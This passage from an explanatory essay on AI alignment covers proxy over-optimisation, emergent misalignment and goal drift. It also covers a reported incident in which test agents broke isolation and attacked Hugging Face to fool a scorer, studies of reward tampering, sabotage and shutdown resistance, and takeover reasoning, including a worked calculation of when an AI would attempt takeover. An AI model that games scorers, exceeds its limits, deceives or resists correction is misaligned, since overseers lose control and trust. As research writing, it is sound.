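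They also study the case where both value and error follow bell curves. If value varies more than error does, stronger optimisation keeps improving the outcome, even though the score becomes a weaker guide to which option is better among the very top scorers. They call this a benign Goodhart's law. The condition matters, because light tails alone don't make a proxy safe. By the standard formula for bell curves, if errors have twice the spread of value and a correlation of −0.75 with it, every extra point of score lowers expected value by a quarter of a point.

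One possible remedy for heavy tails is to cap the score, so that no error can be enormous. Kwa and colleagues point out that this can create a new error if true value is heavy-tailed. For example, an AI trader with capped rewards would get the same reward for losing a thousand dollars as for losing a billion, if both losses were past the cap. A cap also doesn't remove thin spikes, which occur in the railway example and the continuous model even though every value there already lies between 0 and 1.

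## What do today's AI systems show about learned values under pressure?

The theorems about flawed goals prove that dangerous goals exist, but they don't show how often training produces them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer some evidence. Developers train them first on enormous amounts of human text and then with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can yet determine a model's values by examining its internals, so researchers put it under pressure and watch how its behaviour changes.

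### Scores that rise while answers get worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on over-optimisation. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict the labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the gold model had 6 billion.

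They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, has the chatbot write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

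Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the chatbot's usual answers. The early gains depend on α, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of about 150 answers makes d equal to 2 and raises the gold score to its maximum of 1. Choosing the best of about 24 million makes d equal to 4 and erases the whole gain.

Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labelled pairs reduced the damage. Surprisingly, a larger chatbot didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, though they tried only two sizes. The experiment also leaves out any difference between people's labels and what they want.

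Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to study how much the number of labelled pairs matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 pairs. The highest gold score they could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain from 1,000 pairs would take a trillion pairs. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, and doubling the gain would then take only a million. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested their law with human judges or by retraining the chatbot.

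Developers also train models using a language model as a judge, which scores each answer against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions this way. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions, and these scores were not used in training. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's reached 31.2%. The training judge's scores then climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's fell, averaging about 28% over the last 200 of the 600 steps. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

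A model can earn such marks easily. For example, opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary may earn the mark for good organisation, whatever the summary contains. When Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the criteria at each step, the decline slowed but didn't stop, and the science model finished at about 53% instead of 46%. Their stronger judge is also a language model and makes mistakes, but a constant bias couldn't explain why its marks fell while the other judge's rose.

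An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this curve. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Even in the experiments where quality fell, the answers didn't become worthless. The science model still met nearly half the criteria at the end.

### When narrow training changes everything else

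Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Its answers sometimes included statements about wanting to kill people or take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code didn't show this effect.

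*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of bad answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked out afterwards as interesting, but 6% on the 48 they had chosen in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law or car repairs. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also compared activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The training may therefore have drawn out a kind of character the model had already learned from human text.

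If that is right, a small error in one part of an AGI's training could change the system's whole character. But good training might spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the damage from the insecure code.

Later work makes both the effect and the cure look less reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early prevented the effect in five of the seven affected runs while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that developers can avoid the effect with proper training. But larger models were more susceptible, which is worrying if AGI comes from even larger models. Models that initially behaved better also deteriorated more, although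 this may reflect how sensitive they are to any fine-tuning.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor features of the training examples. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately, but this result depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that some remedies make bad behaviour rarer, but that particular prompts, some of them completely harmless, can still trigger it. A model can therefore pass a test and still misbehave when someone phrases a question differently.

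Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice produces models that recommend harmful things. A single "evil" setting inside the model wouldn't fully explain that difference.

### Losing the goal during a long task

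An AI agent, a language model that takes a series of actions by itself, can also stray from its goal without further training. Suppose a charity tells its agent to build libraries, and the agent spends its first hundred decisions raising money for them. If it keeps raising money long after it has enough, fundraising has replaced building libraries as its goal.

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents drift from the goals they are given. They compared agents with a neutral baseline after either giving them a competing goal or having them pursue another goal as a means to the original one. All the agents tended to drift more when the task was long, required them to adapt and put them under adversarial pressure. One cause seems to be that agents increasingly continue the patterns in the record of their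 work as it grows. For example, an agent that has raised money a hundred times might raise more simply because it has been doing it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, cites another long test, in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes).

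These results are only indirect evidence about values. An agent that neglects its vending machines may have lost track of the situation rather than changed its goals. This kind of drift also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so starting a new session removes it. But an AGI that ran the world for decades couldn't easily start over, because it would need its records to keep track of its promises and unfinished work.

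### Agents that attacked the scorer

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer apply once models could manipulate the proxy. The models they studied were too weak to do this, but by July 2026, some models were strong enough to try. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

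METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they looked for ways to fool it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks. Some also ran experiments to help the group, at the risk of failing their own task.

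The agents were trying to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, like the person in the school example who changes pupils' answers. This differs from finding an answer that a fixed scorer overrates. An AGI that ran the economy could similarly raise a reported measure of human welfare by interfering with the surveys.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had limited access. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it.

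Nobody has yet shown what made the agents behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to examine whether the behaviour came from particular parts of training. An experiment at Anthropic, another AI company, suggests that training can produce such behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large model in 80 environments where they knew it could get rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no bad behaviour that would earn a high reward, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself.

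In other experiments, the effects of cheating went further. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage work. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect, in which cheating on real coding tasks made their model more likely to deceive people and undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious.

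Developers try to remove training tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic says this gets harder as models become more advanced, and that pre-release tests still don't reliably find the most worrying behaviour.

### Does it matter that language models understand human values?

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had overturned an expectation he attributed to Yudkowsky and his colleagues, that it would be very hard to get a machine to learn what people value and report it accurately. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from that year, could do this about as well as a thoughtful person. When asked whether a hospital should save money by giving patients less pain relief, it gives a sensible answer, even though nobody wrote down a theory of medicine or ethics for it. Barnett thinks this matters because developers can now use such judgments to train other systems, where they would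 once have had to rely on crude substitutes.

Critics reply that a system can know what people value without caring about it, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also implies. Developers still have to get the system to act on what it understands. Barnett accepts that he has addressed only part of the problem. Readers of Yudkowsky's old posts disagree about whether Barnett is right about what Yudkowsky used to expect, which is mostly a historical question.

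His point does support Grace's doubts about examples in which someone lists human values and forgets one. A language model is trained on text about boredom and consciousness, so it has probably learned that they matter to people.

But training a system on a language model's judgments makes those judgments a proxy. The judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment was a language model, and the model in training still learned to get higher marks for worse answers. A judge that is reliable on ordinary answers can still misjudge answers that training has selected for their high marks. A better judge would probably be harder to fool, but Yang and colleagues' stronger one cost 20 times as much, so they used it only for occasional checks.

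The Hugging Face incident also gives the critics some support, though only a modest amount, because the agents could recognise that the attack wasn't part of their task but went ahead anyway.

### Does training produce alien drives?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that current methods won't produce AI systems with anything like human values. Carlsmith summarises the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) roughly as follows:

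1. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
2. The world that such a system most wants is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and leave a nearly worthless world.

People often compare AI training to evolution, which favoured people who had more surviving descendants but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith thinks this comparison overlooks that early humans had no concept of genes, so evolution couldn't have made them care directly about spreading their genes. A language model, by contrast, learns what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text before developers start rewarding it for being honest and helpful, so training can build on human concepts.

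Carlsmith also objects to how pessimists use the evidence. They often treat a chatbot's threats as a sign that alignment is hard, so he argues they should treat chatbots' good behavior in situations that training didn't cover as a sign that alignment is easier than they thought.

Probability theory supports him on this. Failures can be evidence about a model's drives only if passes are too. Suppose a model with decent values would pass a new kind of test 95% of the time, and a model with alien drives would pass it 70% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds of alien drives over decent values by six, and a pass divides them by about 1.4, so six passes roughly cancel out one failure.

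But those six tests have to be independent. A million polite conversations about recipes are closer to one test than to a million. And a model with alien drives might pass as often as a model with decent values if it detects that it is being tested and behaves well to avoid correction. Passing would then not help us tell the two apart. Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument gives no extra reassurance about AI systems that fake good behaviour, or about whether good behaviour will carry over the first time it really matters.

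He adds that when AI systems have misbehaved, their aims have usually been recognisable, such as finishing a task, helping someone or staying in operation. The Hugging Face agents fit this pattern, since cheating on an exam is familiar human behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of the patterns behind emergent misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, which further supports his point.

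This makes the drives look less alien, though not necessarily safer. An AGI that learned its character from fictional tyrants would be terrible to live under, even if it were easy to understand. Researchers are also more likely to notice and name patterns that resemble something human. Carlsmith himself thinks it quite plausible that a proper understanding of current systems would reveal strange motivations, and he finds some of their recorded reasoning creepy.

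He accepts that the second step of the argument holds for systems that pursue flawed long-term goals as hard as they can. But he disagrees that people need to build such systems, because he thinks AI that follows instructions safely can tolerate more error.

### What happens under much stronger optimisation?

Gao and colleagues chose the best of up to 60,000 answers, and Aouad and colleagues chose from up to 8,192. An AGI that planned an economy could search far more widely, among options that include inventions and institutions nobody has thought of. A smooth curve over the tested range doesn't rule out a sudden collapse beyond it. In the railway example, performance was almost perfect at a power of 50 and disastrous at 150.

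The evidence so far is mixed on what happens as systems get more capable. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models were harder to exploit, and a larger chatbot didn't exploit them more than a smaller one did. But emergent misalignment was more common in larger models, and only fairly capable agents could have attacked Hugging Face. Future systems may also learn in different ways, so today's failures don't prove that AGI would fail.

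The experiments also relied on a judge that was better than the proxy. Yang and colleagues knew that the medical answers had begun to get worse only because they used a stronger judge. If an AGI were more capable than every available judge, people might see only the rising proxy score. Developers can also go back to an earlier version of a chatbot when it gets worse, but nobody could restore a world in which an AGI had already used up the resources or replaced the people.

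## Can an AGI with imperfect values still leave a good future?

The theorems about flawed goals mostly describe machines that pursue those goals as far as they can. An AGI with the same flaws might do much less damage if it pursued its goal less aggressively, or if it refused certain actions even when they would serve that goal. Even an AGI that pursued its goal as far as it could might leave people well off if it cared about them a little, because giving everyone on Earth a good life would use almost none of its resources.

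### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the best-known design for optimising less. It needs a score for each action and a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that someone, such as a competent official, would ordinarily take each action. The quantilizer ranks actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, such as 1%. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution. If q is 1, it imitates the official. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the official might conceivably take.

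*New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes an AI whose job is to cure cancer. A maximiser with a carelessly specified goal might reduce cancer rates by spreading some other fatal disease. A quantilizer probably wouldn't, because almost no doctor would do that.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary actions. The proof assumes that no action does less than zero harm:

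1. Choosing only from the top fraction q makes each action that the quantilizer keeps at most 1/q times as likely as before. The rest become impossible.
2. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times the harm it does.
3. No term in that sum has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so the total hasn't either.

Suppose an ordinary action has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. In the worst case, the score ranks every catastrophic action at the top. All those actions then fall within the top 1%, but they make up only one ten-thousandth of it. The guarantee holds however wrong the score is, which makes it attractive when nobody can write down what people value. According to MIRI, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

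### Where the guarantee stops helping

The guarantee weakens as the quantilizer gets more selective. If q is 0.0001, the chance of catastrophe in the example could be as high as 1%. If q is 0.000001, the bound is 100%, which is no protection.

The risk of catastrophe also grows with the number of decisions. Someone who makes one decision a day for 27 years makes about 10,000. Over that many decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% at the ordinary risk per decision and 63% at the quantilizer's maximum risk. An AGI that governed a planet might make 10,000 important decisions in a week.

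MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that unusual choices can build on each other. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and an official would take each only one time in a hundred. The official would complete all three one time in a million. But if a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chose afresh at each step, the dangerous step might make up its entire top 1% every time, and it would then be certain to cause the disaster. It could avoid this by choosing once among complete plans, but someone would then have to know how likely an official was to follow each one.

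The base distribution is also a problem. Nobody has ever run the world, so it isn't clear which actions would be "ordinary". Treating every possible action as equally ordinary wouldn't help, because gaining power is useful for most goals, and many of the top-scoring actions would probably involve it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies quantilizers of this kind, along with other decision-makers.

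Even a good base distribution could go out of date. An AI whose goal is only a good enough result might reach it by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this if the base distribution made such delegation rare. But delegation would no longer be rare if officials got used to handing decisions to powerful AI.

The same arithmetic limits how much good a quantilizer can do. If an official has a one in a trillion chance of thinking of a plan that would end poverty, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten billion chance.

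The score might leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful actions happen to score higher, the quantilizer will choose only those. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of people has a guarantee. An AGI's decisions could affect the whole future for better or worse, so its situation would be close to this one.

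Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games:

- A car has to reach a finish line but gets points for how far to the right it is. A maximiser stays on the hill on the right.
- A robot has to hop forwards but gets points for leaning forwards. A maximiser falls over.
- A pinball player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want.

Quantilizers that learned from recordings of human play beat the maximisers in all three games. In the hopping game, one also did much better than a machine that just copied people, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the copier.

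*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also finds only a modest benefit, in AI models that control robots. Without selection among possible actions, the robots finished their tasks safely 43.8% of the time. Choosing randomly among 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, raised this by about eight or nine percentage points at some settings. Most of the gain disappeared when the choice was too random, and when it favored high scores too strongly, the robots took actions that had mistakenly been scored too high.

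The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also points out that optimising less can't repair a bad score. Suppose a hospital is scored on how few patients die there, and the only way to improve the score is to turn away dying patients. A system that optimised less would turn away fewer of them, but it wouldn't make anyone healthier.

A quantilizer could therefore make extinction or a worthless future much less likely, provided it made few decisions and ordinary actions were safe. It wouldn't prevent harms that are already common. Officials routinely approve factory farms, so a quantilizer that imitated them probably would too. Because it can't stray far from what people would do, it is more likely to produce a tolerable future than a near-best one.

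### Stopping when things get worse

Neth discusses a simpler way to optimise less, which he calls chill optimisation. People give the machine the best proxy they can think of and let it work until they notice that things are getting worse. Then they stop it, look for a better proxy and start again.

In the example of happiness and beauty, people who stopped the machine just before it began to sacrifice beauty would get 99% of the best possible value. If they noticed the problem only when beauty had fallen from 3 to 2, they would have gained nothing, and if they noticed any later, they would be worse off than when they started.

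Timing is therefore the main difficulty. Neth points out that the effects of optimising a proxy might be delayed. If an AGI stopped funding basic science, for example, people might not notice the damage for decades. Things could also get worse from the start, so the method doesn't guarantee improvement.

The machine also has to let people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that today's language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks it is arguably easier to get machines to accept shutdown than to find the best proxy for every situation. But an AGI that nobody could remove would have to stop itself, and it would do so only if it treated people's complaints as evidence that it had gone too far. Even then, chill optimisation works much better against a slow decline than against sudden extinction.

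### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous in a machine that pursued them hard enough. But he thinks this is a problem for only the first of two designs that Yudkowsky described in 2022. A *sovereign AI*, which accepts no correction, has to want exactly what people would want on reflection. A *corrigible AI* has imperfect values but doesn't take over. People often use "corrigible" more narrowly, for an AI that accepts shutdown and changes to its goals. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build either design.

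Carlsmith's aim is closer to corrigible AI. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse "rogue" actions, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown. Such a system is safe because of how it judges its own actions, whatever kind of world it would prefer. An honest person keeps quiet if what she is about to say would be a lie. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, and she would refuse to lie now even if that led her to tell five lies later. Similarly, Carlsmith's ideal AI checks whether an action follows its instructions now, so it would obey an order to shut down even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards.

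He thinks this kind of motivation can tolerate more error. Refusing rogue actions is more like recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs than searching for the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for recognising cats, but it is a problem for a machine doing that search, as one of Grace's readers suggested.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference would be catastrophic only if one of those cases came up in practice and schmonesty allowed the AI to do something terrible. People's ideas of honesty differ slightly too, and they can still trust each other. Even an AI that tried to be as schmonest as possible wouldn't obviously have a reason to take over the world, whereas an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would. If an AI pursued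 long-term goals only when instructed to, and its idea of following instructions broke down in a strange situation, it might stop pursuing those goals and become useless instead of dangerous.

Some theorists doubt that a very capable AI could work like this, arguing that an agent without one consistent goal will waste resources. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. Carlsmith replies that an honest agent's preferences can be consistent at any moment even if they change over time. He also doubts that some inconsistency would waste much. People who want to get ahead usually do better by becoming more energetic or charming than by making their preferences perfectly consistent.

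Carlsmith hasn't seen an argument that corrigibility is fragile in the way that value might be, but he says he is open to the possibility that there is one nobody has made yet.

An instruction-following AI doesn't control the future while people still make the important decisions, so his argument is partly a reason to avoid or at least postpone an AGI-controlled future. A corrigible AGI could govern only if people told it to and could change their minds. A sovereign AI would act without being asked, and Carlsmith expects even one with perfect values to take over, because flawed and quarrelling humans would be unlikely to create the best possible future on their own.

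### Why would a capable AI refuse power?

According to Carlsmith, whether an AI goes rogue depends on four parts of its motivation:

- *Satisfaction* is how happy it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- *Inhibition* is how averse it is to what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying or killing.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt.
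- *Ambition* is how much it wants the power it would gain.

A rough calculation shows how an AI's satisfaction, inhibitions, ambition and chance of success interact. Suppose an AI values its best permitted option at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and its inhibitions take 5 points off any attempt. An attempt with an 80% chance of success is worth 75 to it, so it follows its instructions. It would prefer to attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above 95%. If nobody could stop it, success would be certain and an attempt would be worth 95, so it would go ahead. The risk of failure wouldn't deter such an AGI, so its satisfaction and inhibitions alone would have to outweigh its ambition. In this example, inhibitions worth more than 10 points would be enough.

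Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with many different drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that AI systems might not have so many drives, and that even if they do, they could want more resources without wanting them enough to take over. The AI in the example prefers 100 to 90 but still follows its instructions when a takeover attempt has an 80% chance of success.

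He takes more seriously the possibility that people will deliberately make AI ambitious so that it can achieve things that take years. But a company that wants profits over the next ten years doesn't need an AI that cares about every galaxy forever. Some useful jobs, such as checking other AI systems for suspicious behaviour, barely require long-term goals. An AI could also pursue a distant goal only because its instructions require it, much as someone might work hard to save children's lives because that is what a good person would do.

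### The nearest route its scruples don't block

The AI would still look for ways to achieve the long-term goals in its instructions, but its scruples would rule some of those ways out. Critics expect a strong optimiser to find the nearest alternative that its scruples allow. If it refuses to lie, for example, it might take over using only true but misleading statements. Carlsmith accepts that this is one of the biggest problems for his approach.

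Suppose there are a million ways to take over the world, and an AI's scruples rule out 99.99% of them, leaving a hundred. An AI that never looks for these probably won't find one by accident, but an AI that searches hard enough will. Small gaps in an AI's scruples are therefore fairly safe when it has little ambition, but become dangerous as its ambition grows.

Giving the AI more human scruples wouldn't solve this. Carlsmith points out that, if the objection is right, even an AI that met the highest human moral standards would find a virtuous way to take over. An AI that refuses to lie might build another AI that will, or its concept of lying might stop applying properly once it understood the world in very different terms.

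An AI that is only somewhat averse to lying might decide that ruling the world is worth a lie. But if its ban on lying is absolute, it might become so obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie that it is useless. Carlsmith therefore thinks scruples should have a large but limited weight, which means a big enough prize could still outweigh them.

Carlsmith answers that people may be able to identify the most important kinds of rogue behaviour in advance, and perhaps simply tell the AI to behave corrigibly. Other instruction-following systems could help them find gaps. One reader of his essay objected that a corrigible system was originally supposed to have no conflict between its goals and its constraints. The reader also doubted that training would instil deep scruples. People follow norms partly because they want to think well of themselves, but an AI whose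 training mostly rewarded results might learn norms only superficially.

This objection is strongest against an AGI that has an ambitious task and can think of far more ways to do it than its makers can. Carlsmith himself thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI to refuse power if it has strange drives. He is more hopeful about less capable systems, and wants people to use them to find a safer way to build later ones.

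If AI follows instructions safely, people can avoid extinction and remain free to aim for a near-best future, though they could also give terrible instructions. If it doesn't and takes over, what happens to people depends on whether its goals include any concern for them.

### How little concern would be enough?

Carlsmith's concession about slightly wrong goals has an exception. A machine that optimised for such goals might still create something valuable if it also gave some weight to exactly the right values. Even a small weight could achieve a lot if those values are *satiable*, meaning that a small share of the available resources would almost fully satisfy them.

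In a 2021 paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom discussed sharing the world with digital minds, some of which might get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. They compared three policies: giving humans everything, giving the digital minds everything, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The last policy would produce about 99.99% as much total welfare as giving the digital minds everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything, because the economy would be vastly larger than today's.

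An AGI with strange goals could divide resources in the same way. Suppose it controls all the Sun's energy and values its own projects in proportion to the energy they get. Human welfare rises quickly with the first energy people receive, then levels off. A share *x* of the energy gives people *x*/(*x* + *a*) of their maximum possible welfare, where *a* is one billionth. A billionth of the Sun's energy, roughly twice what reaches Earth now, would give them half the maximum. The AGI divides the energy to maximize a weighted sum of human welfare and the value of its own projects.

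| Weight on human welfare | Share of energy people get | Share of possible welfare they achieve |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1 millionth | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 31 billionths | 97% |
| One in 100 million | 2 billionths | 68% |
| One in a billion or less | None | 0% |

A weight of one in a million is enough for people to get nearly everything they could want. But below one in a billion, the AGI gains more by using even the first bit of energy for its own projects, so people get none. A token weight on beauty failed in Neth's example for the same reason, so a tiny weight is enough only if what people want takes extremely little energy.

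The answer depends on what people want from the future. Good lives for everyone now alive would take a tiny share of the available resources, but someone who wants as many good lives as possible would always want more. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, humans get 0.01% of resources and the other 99.99% supports happy digital minds. An AGI might instead spend that 99.99% on something worthless. On a linear view, where value is proportional to the resources used well, 99.99% of the possible value would then be lost, even though humans would still have two million of 20 billion galaxies.

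### Would an AGI be slightly kind?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is plausible that an AGI would have at least this much concern for people. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he argued that people care a little about whether weaker creatures get what they want. People kill cows when it helps them achieve something, but not for a completely trivial reason. He thought humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of the weak creatures that happened to exist.

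In April 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. So he thought that a takeover, if it happened, had about a 50% chance of killing most people.

Soares and Yudkowsky reply that an AGI may have no kindness. They argue that people evolved kindness under particular conditions, which AI training doesn't reproduce. Yudkowsky also argued in 2024 that someone won't necessarily be generous just because they would be giving up little. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 was of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. The comparison shows that even a small sacrifice requires some concern for the recipient, which Christiano can accept, but it doesn't show that such concern is unlikely. Most rich people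 give some money away, and an AGI would need to be generous to only one planet.

Carlsmith, writing after Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, takes seriously the worry that kindness is a fairly narrow target and that people acquired theirs partly by accident, but he thinks some of its causes might be general enough to apply to AI as well. He also sees a case that the characters AI companies now train their systems to play could be closer to some ideals of human virtue than many people are, though it is disputed whether a character reflects the system's real drives.

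The comparison with cows offers limited comfort, because people care about farm animals a little and still keep billions of them in misery for meat. Slight concern protects the weak from someone who would gain nothing by harming them, but not from someone who would gain a lot. An AGI securely in charge would probably have little use for people, but while it was still taking power, they could be a threat, which would give it a reason to harm them.

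Suppose that leaving people free added a one in a thousand chance that they would build a rival AGI and the first AGI would lose everything. If the first AGI gave their welfare a weight of one in a million, it would sacrifice their welfare to avoid that risk. It might disarm people instead of killing them, if that were about as easy and reliable. Slight kindness would therefore protect people better if they had already handed over power than if the AGI had to take it from them.

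### Concern for a distorted idea of people

An AGI might also care about something that resembles people but isn't quite them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to keeping pets. People who liked having wolves around eventually bred them into dogs. Similarly, an AGI that enjoyed human conversation might replace people with machines it found better company.

In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current methods are too crude to produce an AI that has learned every human value except one, and he no longer thinks such an AI is the main danger. He expects an AI to learn some values roughly right in training, but thinks that what would satisfy them best could be very different from what people hoped. The same could happen with kindness, and Carlsmith sympathises with the concern that it too might have to be exactly right if an AGI optimised it very hard.

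Giving people a small share of resources doesn't solve this problem. An AGI that spent a millionth of the Sun's energy on "human happiness", but thought happiness was just a pattern of brain activity, could keep everyone motionless and blissful on a drip. Hedonists might approve, but many other people would think the future had lost nearly all its value. If it takes few resources to please people, it also takes few to mistreat them, so an AGI with even a very slight interest in watching people fight could easily satisfy it.

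Christiano distinguished caring whether actual cows get what they want, the kind of concern he had in mind, from liking the look of cows, a taste an AGI might satisfy better with cow-shaped objects. An AGI with the first kind of concern wouldn't need to understand human values in detail. It could give people a planet and enough energy, leave them alone, and let them work out how to live. It would still need to know who counts as a person and what leaving them alone involves, but those are simpler questions than what makes a life go well.

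This kind of concern would prevent extinction. If good lives for a few billion people are most of what matters, the result would also be close to the best possible future, although republican theorists of freedom would object that people were free only because the AGI let them be. On a linear view, almost all the value would be lost unless the AGI's own projects were worth something. People who mainly want to prevent suffering might judge it differently, because a protected planet where people went on farming animals as they do now would contain a great deal of suffering, while a world of paperclips would contain none. Carlsmith notes that fragility is much less of a problem on such views, because they mostly require the absence of certain things.

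## Would other humans' values, or an AI's own, do any better?

If an AGI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, a human in charge might ruin it too. Other people's values also differ from yours, and strong optimisation could magnify that difference. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether someone who thinks value is fragile can consistently trust anybody else with the future.

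### Is everyone else a paperclip maximiser?

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Sufficiently capable agents seek power, and after AGI some agent will push the future very hard towards whatever it values most.
2. Two sets of values can agree about familiar cases and still disagree completely about the extreme cases that such an agent would seek out.
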